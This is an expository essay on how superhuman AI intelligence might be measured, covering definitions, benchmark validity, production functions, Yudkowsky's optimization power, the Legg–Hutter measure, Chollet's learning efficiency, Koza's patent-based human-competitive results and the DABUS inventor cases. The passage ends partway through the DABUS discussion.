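# Measuring superhuman intelligence by patents, economic output and benchmarks

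## What counts as superhuman, and what a test of it must do

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) usually means an AI system that far exceeds human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system about as capable as a person across the same range, though Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, find no consensus on its meaning in industry or academia. People have proposed testing whether a machine has passed human intelligence by counting its patents, timing it against experts, comparing its scores with human scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks, marked the same way for every system), or looking at the money it earns. In each case the tester infers intelligence, which nobody can observe directly, from something that is easy to observe.

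If patent offices granted 10,000 patents next year on the inventions of a single AI system, that count alone would not show that the system was superhuman. The US office granted 323,272 patents in 2025, and Samsung received the most of any company, with 7,054, according to IFI CLAIMS's *2025 U.S. Trends & Insights*. But Guinness World Records' *Most patents credited as inventor* (2025) credits one man, Shunpei Yamazaki, with 20,120 patents in several countries. He heads a company, the Semiconductor Energy Laboratory, and took a career to reach that figure. The AI would have taken a year, with unspecified amounts of computing power and help from engineers and attorneys, who chose the problems and wrote the applications. The grants would show that examiners found 10,000 applications legally good enough, but not whether any of the inventions was beyond a competent engineer, whether the system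 could do anything besides invent, or what Samsung's laboratories would have produced on the same budget.

The word "superhuman" is incomplete, then, until someone says on which tasks, compared with which people, and with what resources on each side.

### Tasks, people and resources

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *AI as IA* (2025) reports that he left open how such an intellect would be built and whether it would be conscious, and that he also allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Domain-specific systems are not ASI in the sense used here, because they are superhuman in only one field.

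Other definitions cover different ranges of tasks. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", which leaves out whatever nobody pays for. Goldfeder and colleagues object to any range modelled on human abilities, because people are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player in history, who plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little of any of these and handle only a small fraction of possible problems. Whoever is right, "superhuman" is a comparative word and needs a human yardstick. But the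 Carlsen example shows that the best human performance may be quite low on the scale of what is possible, so knowing that a system exceeds it gives little indication of by how much.

Whether a result counts as superhuman depends even more on which people the machine is compared with. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare machines with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, scoring GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. *Stop treating \`AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition of "AI+" as an AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) sets a higher standard, "much smarter than the best human brains in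 practically every field", and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves the word superintelligence for feats that no collection of humans could manage. The same test result can be superhuman by the first of these standards and unremarkable by the last.

Comparing a system with the best person is also statistically difficult. Burnell and colleagues would place a system on the distribution of human scores. They consider asking it to match the highest score in the sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. A random sample can miss the best people. If a fraction *p* of all people with some skill are better than the machine, a random sample of *n* people has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of including none of them. For *p* = 0.3% and *n* = 1,000, that chance is about 5%. A machine could therefore beat a thousand randomly chosen practitioners even if 3,000 in every million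 were better than it. Testers can use rankings to find the strongest chess player, but few other fields have such rankings.

Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to work under the same conditions, with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. This is difficult because a modern AI model works inside a harness, the software that supplies it with tools, memory and instructions. They would test the model and harness together, but they concede that the intelligence credited to the model would then depend on its harness, rather as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, leave open whether the people should have tools as well, including AI tools. They suggest that a self-driving car should compete with a driver who has modern driver-assistance, since that is the driver it would replace.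 This comparison is useful to someone choosing a car but less useful for measuring intelligence, because a person who borrows the machine's abilities is a poor standard for judging those abilities.

### Faster, more numerous, or better

Time and numbers are also resources, and Bostrom includes them in his classification of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many general domains vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent, so it can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

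The forms suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of searching for a single fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people would be only a little quicker than one. Adding people helps more when the work splits into independent parts. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually build the others, so all three could reach the same results in the long run, if only indirectly.

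Ten thousand patents in a year could come from one mind of ordinary inventiveness running very fast, or from a few thousand copies of it running at normal speed. Neither would need an idea that a good engineer could not have. The rate of output would be superhuman, but a tester could not tell from the count alone whether the quality of the ideas was too.

### Levels, and a bar that nobody can set up

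Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and replaced the single threshold with a scale, the Levels of AGI. The scale rates both performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is how wide a range of tasks it does that well. Above the lowest AI level, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English essays are compared only with those of people who are literate and fluent in English.

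| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | image generators such as Imagen |
| 4, Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
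| 5, Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero |

A general system must reach the level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, and one that does so at level 5 is an ASI. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues put the chatbots of the day at level 1 among general systems and left every higher general level empty. They leave open which tasks count and what share of them a system must master. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who find a plain division into narrow and general too coarse and propose five degrees of generality for AI agents. Rating even narrow systems leaves much room for judgement. *AI as IA* gives Deep Blue as an example of domain-specific superintelligence, but the table places it one level below superhuman.

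The most demanding recent description comes from another Google DeepMind group. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use AGI to mean a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it should do so on virtually all tasks of human interest, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to the technology and books of 2010 because human ability grows with human tools. Without a fixed date, the standard would keep rising, and in the extreme case a group of people could match any ASI by building one and having it solve the problem.

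With 10,000 experts, the smallest group that fits the description, the humans would put 100,000 years of work into one problem, against at most one year for the machine. Nobody can run this as an experiment. No institution could hire a whole research field and coordinate it perfectly, the experts could not forget what they have learned since 2010, and by the time they finished, the AI under test would be ten years out of date. The process would also have to be repeated for every task. Some fields of that size did spend a decade on one problem, and their results offer a partial substitute, but a model that has read those results no longer has to find them. Genewein and colleagues call the groups hypothetical and mean the bar to give a rough idea of distance. The underlying mathematical measure of intelligence is the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable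 tasks.

### Proxies and what makes them valid

Testers therefore use proxies, which are measurable things, such as a score, a patent count or revenue, that stand in for something they cannot measure directly. A proxy becomes an operational test when someone adds a procedure and states what result would count as showing the property. For example, "10,000 patents in a year shows superhuman intelligence" is an operational test because anyone can check whether it has happened, though a result that is easy to check may still be weak evidence of the property.

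Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a measurement captures the property it is said to capture. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, traces the idea to Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts rulers and scales, which measure length and weight directly, with AI benchmarks, which indirectly measure abstract qualities that have no definite metric. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several ways to examine construct validity. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important aspects of the property, and a patent count omits most of what people call intelligence. A test has predictive validity if its results forecast later performance. It has discriminant validity if its results do not follow those of tests for something else. A patent count would fail that standard if it rose and fell with a company's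 legal budget as closely as with the inventiveness of its staff. Benchmarks also have trouble with discriminant validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), an audit of fifty-six benchmarks, found that rankings of models agreed as closely between benchmarks for different abilities as between benchmarks for the same ability.

A test can also lose its validity when it is given to a different kind of test-taker. Burden imagines giving a dog a written intelligence test that works well on people. The dog scores zero, in part because it cannot read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence. Patents could instead lead us to overestimate a machine's abilities. A person with a hundred patents can almost certainly also read a contract and explain the work to an apprentice, because such abilities tend to come together in people. Patents are therefore a fair sign of a person's other abilities.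 Hendrycks and colleagues found a much more "jagged" profile in AI models, which were strong in knowledge and very weak in long-term memory. We therefore need separate evidence that a machine with one ability has the others.

A proxy may be sound when it is proposed and become less reliable later. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies it to AI benchmarks. At first, a high score goes with the ability the benchmark's makers had in mind. Once developers compete for the score, they may train on public data that contains the questions, or report only their favourable results.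 The score then rises even if the ability does not, and it increasingly measures the effort that went into raising it. Similarly, announcing that 10,000 patents will prove superintelligence gives every AI company a reason to file more patents.

### Four questions for any proxy

How strongly a proxy supports a claim of superhuman intelligence depends on who could pass without being superhuman, who could fail despite being superhuman, whether the scale continues above the human level, and whether anyone counts the resources used.

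A false pass occurs when a system meets the test without being superhuman in the sense claimed. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes better than the world's leading scientists, would pass any test confined to that task. Enough mediocre systems may together pass any test that measures total output.

A false fail occurs when a superhuman system does not pass the test. Burden's dog shows one cause, a mismatch between the test-taker and the form of the test. Morris and colleagues describe another, in which laws, ethical objections or social habits keep people from using a system for valuable work it may be able to do. They conclude that a definition of AGI should depend on what a system could do, not on whether it is deployed. This principle counts against economic tests in particular, but also against patent counts, which depend on someone deciding to file. IBM's US patents fell by almost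 50% in 2022, to 4,329, according to Jenner & Block's *IBM No Longer Tops in Annual U.S. Patents Issued*, but the count alone doesn't show whether the company had become less inventive or had changed its filing policy.

Whether a test's scale has a ceiling depends on how the tester built it. A test with a hundred questions cannot record more than a hundred right answers, and Burden points out that two systems scoring 99% may differ greatly in ability if the test cannot separate strong performers. Percentiles also have a ceiling. Levels of AGI puts any two systems that outperform every human at level 5, so its scale cannot show whether one is far ahead of the other. PatCounts and revenue have no such ceiling, which is a good part of their appeal, but they may rise for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

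Resources are the easiest of the four to leave out, because they seldom appear in the result. In a table, a score of 90% from one attempt looks the same as one picked from a thousand attempts. A patent register lists inventors and owners, but not the computing power they used or the drafts they discarded before filing.

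## Whether intelligence can be defined by what it produces

Economists account for resources with a standard tool, the production function, which gives output as a function of inputs such as labour, computing power, equipment and skill. In October 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, urged the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to think about intelligence in these terms. Yudkowsky had proposed to measure how much a system achieves and divide by the resources it uses, and Hanson thought the division made little sense. The exchange was a side issue in their larger debate over whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). But it bears on every test that infers intelligence from outputs such as patents or revenue.

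### The production function

A very simple production function for an AI system would be

Y = A × Cᵝ

In the equation Y = AC^β, Y is the system's output, such as the number of working designs it delivers in a year, and C is the computing power it uses. The exponent β describes how strongly output responds to computing power. At β = 0.5, quadrupling the computing power doubles the output. A covers everything else that makes the system productive. A realistic version would also have terms for data, laboratory time and human help, and an economist would estimate the parameters from records of past work. Intelligence would then be defined as A, or some part of it.

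Dividing output by resources assumes that β = 1, so that doubling the computing doubles the output, which is often false. A rich man who can do nothing useful with another million dollars achieves less per dollar once he has it, but he has not become less intelligent. Hanson preferred to ask how much output rises when one input rises a little and the others stay the same, a rate that can change as the inputs grow. He did not think this would be easy, because someone would have to group very different tasks into a few kinds of output and then decide which of a system's inputs and features count as its intelligence.

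Yudkowsky replied in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) that a good definition should give a quantity and should not take human beings as its model. To illustrate the second point, he imagined the Wright brothers designing their aircraft to a "Fly-Q" test standardized on the average pigeon. A definition should also separate what intelligence does from what a familiar mind looks like. The Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell it from a person, does not do this. Anything indistinguishable from a bird can fly, but knowing this does not help anyone build an aeroplane. A definition should leave room for creative shortcuts, such as taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand, which is against the rules of chess but may be allowed in real life. And it should give a high value to something that can build a Dyson sphere (a shell of solar collectors around a star)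 and a low one to something that could not build a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted to.

He expected production functions to have the most trouble with two other criteria. A definition should let an observer compare minds that want different things, and recognise intelligence from behaviour without assuming what a mind wants.

The first difficulty is measuring output. A car factory's output can be counted because the cars are interchangeable, but information goods are not. A second copy of a file adds little value, so every information good worth having is unique. If a writer draws on a thousand memories to produce one essay, it is unclear how much he has used or how much he has made. Economists compare unlike goods by their market prices, but Yudkowsky objected that this only leaves the valuation to someone else: "A society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations."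 His objection matters more as the machine gets better, because the price of an invention reflects what human buyers understand of it, and they may understand little of an invention that no human could have made.

Inputs raise a similar problem. Suppose that a mind treats one unit of memory as worth two units of processor time. An observer cannot tell whether memory really is twice as valuable or whether the mind uses its processors half as well as it should. Assuming that the mind already balances its resources perfectly would let the observer compare the algorithms inside it, but that assumes the competence being measured. Market prices for inputs do not help, because a more capable system might value the same resources quite differently. Uranium ore, for example, was worth little to people who used it to colour glass. Studies of what human IQ is worth in the labour market do not help either,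 because they cover only differences among people, a limit Yudkowsky illustrated by asking how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund.

These objections matter most when someone wants a single figure for the intelligence of an unfamiliar mind. They matter much less when two systems reach the same result on the same task, because nobody has to value the output, and a tester can simply compare the amounts of input if the inputs are of the same kind. Yudkowsky ended up close to this position. He wanted resources in the definition because otherwise natural selection, which had 3.85 billion years and a vast number of trials to produce eyes and wings, would look as intelligent as a human engineer. But he admitted that his own division by resources was "handwaving", and he thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which a system ranks above another if it does better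 with the same resources. Such an ordering doesn't rank two systems if the one that does better also uses more resources.

### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky's own measure of achievement, which he had set out two days earlier in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), does without prices. It needs a list of possible outcomes and the system's preferences among them:

optimization power = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

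An outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. One in a million scores about 20 bits, and one in a trillion about 40. Each additional bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good. The measure ranks outcomes by the system's own preferences, so it can compare a chess program with a bridge designer. The observer has to infer those preferences from behaviour, and should do so only if it makes the behaviour easier to predict. If a coin always comes up heads, for example, saying that it wants heads doesn't improve the prediction.

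Counting outcomes equally also assumes that each was equally likely to begin with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several such measures, therefore includes a default distribution, the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing. A system then scores few bits for a result that would probably have happened anyway.

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization, which means hitting small targets in many fields with few resources, so he did not equate it with bits alone. He admitted that nobody can calculate the bits for the vast majority of real problems. To score a new antibiotic, a tester would have to count every possible molecule and know what fraction of them would work at least as well. He accepted this limitation in order to meet his other criteria, and defended the measure as an ideal for judging cruder methods, much as statisticians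 use ideal rules of inference that they cannot apply in full.

Even in the ideal case, the score depends on the size of the space being counted. A commenter on the original post gave the example of compressing the human genome by finding the shortest program that reproduces it. The task is equally hard whether one counts all programs up to one gigabyte or all programs up to ten. But the larger space adds 72 billion bits to the score of anyone who finds a good short program, because it contains vastly more bad programs and no more good ones.

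The philosopher Toby Ord raised a more basic objection in the comments. He compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million binary digits. In the first, the digits must all be the same. Only two strings qualify, so a success is worth 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form a music file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so a success is worth fewer bits. Yet the second task is hard, while a few lines of code can solve the first.

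Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the short program immediately and overlook the work of inventing it. Someone who could only submit random strings and hear "right" or "wrong" would find it harder than the song. This is true, but in saying so he concedes Ord's point about testing. The bits measure how rare a good outcome is among random ones, and very rare solutions may be very easy to find. Another reader observed that a village idiot who learns the password to a huge abandoned bank account can suddenly achieve far more improbable things than Einstein. Yudkowsky's condition about many fields is meant to exclude such one-off tricks, but he gave no procedure for combining the fields into a score.

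### Reward in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions of intelligence, reduced them to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed that idea as a formula. They rejected IQ as a model because it only ranks a person within a group, and machines may differ from one another by many orders of magnitude. They based their method on animal research. Experimenters can't explain a task to a rat, so they reward it for doing well, and Legg and Hutter test machines the same way. They also saw a problem with measuring success by output, remarking that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if the measure were number of offspring.

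The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E

- π is the agent, described as a rule that picks the next action from everything the agent has seen and done so far.
- μ is one environment, a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. E contains every computable environment in which the total reward cannot exceed 1.
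- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.
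- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Success in the 10-bit environment therefore counts as much as equal success in 1,024 environments of 20 bits each. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their effort to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. Under these weights, excellence at running a hospital would add almost nothing to an agent's score because the task takes a very long description, while success at a trivial guessing game would add a good deal.

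Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and K is uncomputable even for a single environment. A tester can find a short program that generates the environment, but to show that it is the shortest they would have to rule out every shorter one. No general method can tell whether a program that is still running will eventually produce the right result or run forever. K also depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but that is enough to change which environments count as simplest and so carry the most weight. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and approximate it by running agents in a random sample of short programs. The resulting score depends on the chosen language and has little bearing on the world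 in which people work.

### Skill and the learning of skill

Both Yudkowsky and Legg and Hutter start from how well a system does. François Chollet, an AI researcher, starts from how it came to do well. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, over some range of tasks, given what it started with, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differed from that experience. Skill itself is "merely the output of the process of intelligence". *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) puts the definition as a ratio:

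intelligence = speed of acquiring new skills ÷ (experience + prior knowledge + built-in structure)

Chollet's argument directly challenges output tests. He argues that unlimited training data, or unlimited knowledge built in by programmers, can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks and still leave it unable to handle one its makers did not prepare it for. Two students who score 95% on an exam have the same skill at it, but if one studied for an evening and the other for two years, most people would call the first more intelligent.

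Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency has its own difficulties. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, though he grants that such efficiency is a sign of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, finds that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially, while Chollet's may be so narrow that his ARC-AGI benchmarks, sets of abstract puzzles that are easy for people, measure only aptitude for that kind of puzzle. Learning efficiency is also hard to calculate, because its denominator includes innate knowledge, and nobody knows how much of that evolution has built into a newborn child.

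Chollet's measure also fits poorly with the usual meaning of superintelligence. Suppose a system trained on more material than a million people could read, surpassed every expert in every field, and then stopped learning. It might rank below a schoolchild by Chollet's measure, even though it would far exceed human performance on virtually all existing tasks. Its learning efficiency would be a misleading guide to whether it could run a company or design a weapon, at least until the work changed.

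### Equal output, a thousand times the computing

Differences in resources have complicated claims about machine intelligence since at least Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. Edge's *Humans* notes that Kasparov used about as much energy as a light bulb and considered perhaps three moves a second, while Deep Blue used far more energy and examined hundreds of millions of positions. The match did not settle which player used its resources better.

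In a hypothetical case, two AI systems each design a heat exchanger for the same customer, and each delivers a design that ranks among the best 1 in 1,024 possible designs. The small system produces only one design. The large system draws 1,000 designs at random, tests them all in a simulator and delivers the best, using 1,000 times as much computing. It needs only moderate luck, because 1,000 random designs will include one this good about 62% of the time. The customer pays the same for both designs, so the systems are equal if judged by output alone.

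If the two systems produce equal output, the small one must have the larger A in the production function above, but how much larger depends on β. If output rises in proportion to computing (β = 1), the small system is 1,000 times as productive. At β = 0.5 it is about 32 times as productive, and at β = 0.1 only about twice. A tester cannot work out β from one result per system. As Hanson pointed out, the tester has to vary the computing and measure how the output changes.

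The two systems again have equal optimization power, at 10 bits each. Yudkowsky's partial ordering puts the small one ahead, because it could presumably do better still with the large system's resources. If its designs are spread evenly over the best 1 in 1,024, the best of 1,000 of them will be about one in a million, or 20 bits, while the large system with the same computing has 10. Comparing the two at equal computing therefore shows a difference that was not visible in the designs they delivered. Bits per second would be a poor substitute for this comparison. Richard Kennaway, commenting on MinibearRex's 2012 repost of *Measuring Optimization Power*, noted that it makes the score proportional to clock speed, and nobody can make a desk calculator intelligent by running it a billion times faster. Another proposal, in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), is that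 the bits already include the cost of computing. That is true only if the system's preferences include that cost. If they cover both a good design and a low electricity bill, the large system has reached a worse outcome and earns fewer bits.

The Legg–Hutter formula gives the two systems the same score for this task because it has no term for computation and sets no time limit on choosing an action. The large system would fall behind only in other environments, particularly those where it cannot try out a bad idea without consequences, as when a surgeon has no simulator.

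Chollet's ratio has no term for computing either, so the factor of 1,000 doesn't affect it. The ratio depends on how each system arrived at its design. The small system's one good design would be impressive if engineers had trained it on twenty earlier heat exchangers, but might be little more than recall if they had trained it on a million. The large system needed no examples, but if it draws another 1,000 random designs for the next customer, it has learned nothing. Although both systems satisfied the customer, quite possibly neither is intelligent in Chollet's sense.

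### Falling back on economic success

None of the theoretical definitions yields a number for a real system at work, so one alternative is to measure intelligence by the money a system earns. Critics regard this as giving up on the concept as soon as it becomes difficult. Professional sport earns enormous sums without being a great intellectual achievement, and a mathematician may prove an important theorem that nobody will ever pay for. Prices also depend on scarcity and on human buyers. A machine far more capable than people could change both, so money might no longer be a usable measure of its intelligence. Revenue depends on the rest of the economy too, where a single bottleneck can hold up everything else.

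The usual argument for defining intelligence by what it produces is that people care about output. A patient who needs a drug does not mind whether the system that found it had one good idea or tried a thousand bad ones. A government worried about a hostile AI wants to know what the AI can do, and so does a rival with incompatible goals. For these purposes, an unintelligent person with the password to a powerful system is more powerful than Einstein without it, whether or not anyone would call that person more intelligent.

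That answer justifies measuring output, but it does not make output a measure of intelligence. The difference matters even to someone with purely practical interests, because past output predicts future output only while the conditions that produced it last. The large system will keep producing good heat exchangers as long as it has a simulator and cheap computing. When a new disease appears and each trial takes months and puts patients at risk, the system cannot make its thousand attempts, and nobody could have predicted this from its sales record.

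## Inventions good enough to patent as a test of machines

Another proposed test is whether a single result produced by a machine is good enough to patent. The test is appealing because patent examiners have to judge whether a design is inventive, which customers don't care about when they buy a product. Proponents argue that if a person would have earned a patent for the result, the machine has done something we would call inventive in a person. The standard is also older than AI, so nobody designed it to favor computer programs.

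The details vary between countries, but an examiner mainly checks that an invention is

- new, meaning that no earlier patent, paper or product (the "prior art") already contains it;
- not obvious, meaning that it goes beyond what a person of ordinary skill in the field would have found obvious from the prior art;
- useful, which is rarely hard to show;
- sufficiently disclosed, meaning that a skilled person could make and use it from the description in the application.

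The examiner does not check whether the invention is important, how hard it was to make, or whether anyone will buy it. Strong sales can support an argument that an invention was not obvious, but an applicant doesn't need them. Under US law, how someone made an invention cannot count against it, so an invention made by lucky accident can get the same patent as one that took ten years of brilliant work.

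This makes sense for an office that wants useful ideas published, but it leaves out most of what someone testing machines would want to know. A patent requires only slightly more than ordinary skill, and people earn hundreds of thousands of them a year. A machine that earns one has at best done one piece of work that an ordinary engineer would not have found routine. A far more capable machine could fail the test if its strengths were in mathematics or basic science, because theorems and laws of nature are not patentable in themselves.

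### Koza's human-competitive results

John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford University, turned the idea into an operational test. He worked on genetic programming, a method in which a computer breeds programs over many generations by keeping the better ones, altering them and recombining their parts. He called a result "human-competitive" if it met at least one of eight criteria. A result met the first criterion if it duplicated a previously patented invention, improved on one, or would qualify today as a patentable new invention.

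Koza's *36 Human-Competitive Results Produced by Genetic Programming*, last updated in December 2003, lists 23 of the 36 results under this criterion. Eleven infringed earlier patents, ten did the same job as a patented invention without infringing, and the list presents two as patentable new inventions. Most of the 23 are electrical circuits or controllers. "Human-competitive" could be a modest standard among the other results, which include a football-playing program that ranked in the middle of 34 human-written programs at the 1998 RoboCup.

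One entry on the list is a controller, a device that holds some quantity, such as the temperature of a furnace, at a chosen value. Most industrial controllers are of the PID type (proportional, integral, derivative). They measure the error *e*, which is the gap between the chosen value and the actual one, and add together a correction for its present size, one for its accumulated past and one for its rate of change. The evolved controller had a fourth term, for the rate at which the rate of change is itself changing:

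correction = a × e + b × ∫e dt + c × de/dt + d × d²e/dt²

Koza's group gave the computer the standard blocks from which control engineers build such devices, including amplifiers, adders, integrators and differentiators, but not this formula. The run began with a large population of random arrangements of these blocks. A simulator connected each arrangement to a model of the system to be controlled and scored it by how quickly and closely the system followed a change in the chosen value. The computer then bred a new generation, mainly from the better arrangements, scored it the same way, and repeated the process many times.

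The best controller from the run outperformed one that experts had published, by the experts' own criteria. It also fell within a patent that Harry Jones received in 1942. An examiner would have rejected a new application for it because Jones's patent was prior art, but under Koza's criterion the same patent counted in the machine's favour.

The case for counting rediscoveries is that Jones's idea was inventive when he had it, and the computer reached it without seeing his patent. But people had already done much of the work. They chose a problem they knew could be solved, wrote the scoring rule and supplied blocks sufficient to solve it. Those blocks included a differentiator, so the novel term required only two differentiators in a row. Finding the right arrangement among a vast number of bad ones was still an achievement, but much narrower than Jones's.

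The two results Koza claimed as new are a set of rules for tuning PID controllers, which outperformed those engineers commonly used, and three controllers of a different type. The US patent office granted a patent on this work in 2005. It names Martin Keane, Koza and Matthew Streeter as the inventors.

### The Humies

In 2004 Koza's criteria became the rules of an annual competition, the Humies, held at the main conference on evolutionary computation (the family of methods that includes genetic programming). Koza pays for the prizes, usually $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000, according to *Humies Awards* by SIGEVO, the field's professional group. The Humies organisers record that in the first year five judges accepted 6 of the 11 entries as human-competitive. An antenna that a computer had evolved for a NASA mission shared the top award. A year later, Koza and two colleagues won a silver for re-inventing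 six patented lens systems.

The judges are specialists in evolutionary computation, not patent examiners, and "would qualify as patentable" is their opinion. Nobody has to search the prior art or file an application. Few winners relied on the patent criterion. *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive ("HUMIE") Winners* (Kannappan, Spector and colleagues, 2014) counted how many of the 42 winners from 2004 to 2013 met each criterion. Two of its authors were competition insiders, with eight Humies between them.

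| Original criterion | Winners that met it |
|---|---|
| A. Patented in the past, an improvement on a patented invention, or patentable today | 10 |
| B. At least equal to a result that a peer-reviewed journal once accepted as new | 20 |
| C. At least equal to a result in an archive that recognised experts maintain | 8 |
| D. Publishable as a new scientific result in its own right | 29 |
| E. At least equal to the latest human solution in a long series of improvements | 25 |
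| F. At least equal to something that was an achievement in its field when first discovered | 25 |
| G. Solves a problem of indisputable difficulty | 26 |
| H. Holds its own or wins in a regulated competition with human contestants | 9 |

Most winners met several criteria, about 3.6 on average. Fewer than a quarter met the patent criterion, even though these researchers had adopted patentability as a sign of machine invention. More than two-thirds had a result that was publishable as new science.

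In 2026 the organisers cut the list to four criteria, according to the Humies' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004*. A result now qualifies if it would be patentable today as a new invention, if a peer-reviewed journal has published it as new science, if it beats the latest human solution to a long-standing or previously unsolved problem of indisputable difficulty, or if it wins a competition against people or their programs. Rediscoveries no longer qualify, nor do results that only equal a human result or finish in the middle of a competition. The 11 results on Koza's list that infringe patents would probably have difficulty meeting the new patent criterion. The ten that do the job of a patented invention in a different way might still meet it, if the difference was not obvious.

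The stricter wording makes each pass more impressive, but still not evidence of general intelligence. Koza's two new inventions would presumably satisfy it, yet the software that produced them could not read a sentence. To design even a pump, the program would have needed people to supply new blocks, a new simulator and a new scoring rule. The result is therefore a clear false pass if the test is meant to show human-level intelligence or more, though Koza himself claimed only that particular results were competitive.

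Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, raised the count of human-competitive results to at least 76 and found that their number and complexity had broadly grown with computing power. He predicted that more computing power would bring more such results. Much of the rise in output may have come from a larger C in the production function, without a comparable rise in intelligence.

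### DABUS and the human inventor

A register of machine inventions would at least let testers study more than the examples researchers choose to publicise. Patent applications by Stephen Thaler, an American physicist and computer scientist, might have started one. In 2018 he applied in Britain for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency beacon, stating that he was not the inventor. He later named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor, and said it had conceived both products by itself after training only in general knowledge of the field.

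Thaler lost almost everywhere he tried to have his AI system, DABUS, recognised as an inventor. In 2022 the US appeals court for patent cases held that only natural persons can be inventors, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following year. Britain's Supreme Court ruled against him in December 2023. Managing IP's *Australia's top court kills DABUS and landmark AI inventor ruling* reports that an Australian court initially accepted an AI inventor, but the country's top court ended the case. R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know* also lists refusals by the European Patent Office, South Korea, Taiwan and New Zealand. His one clear success was in South Africa, which granted a patent without examining whether the invention was new or obvious. Germany's Federal Patent Court accepted wording that names Thaler as the inventor and adds that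 he prompted DABUS to create the invention, but Thaler objected that DABUS "is not a prompting system".

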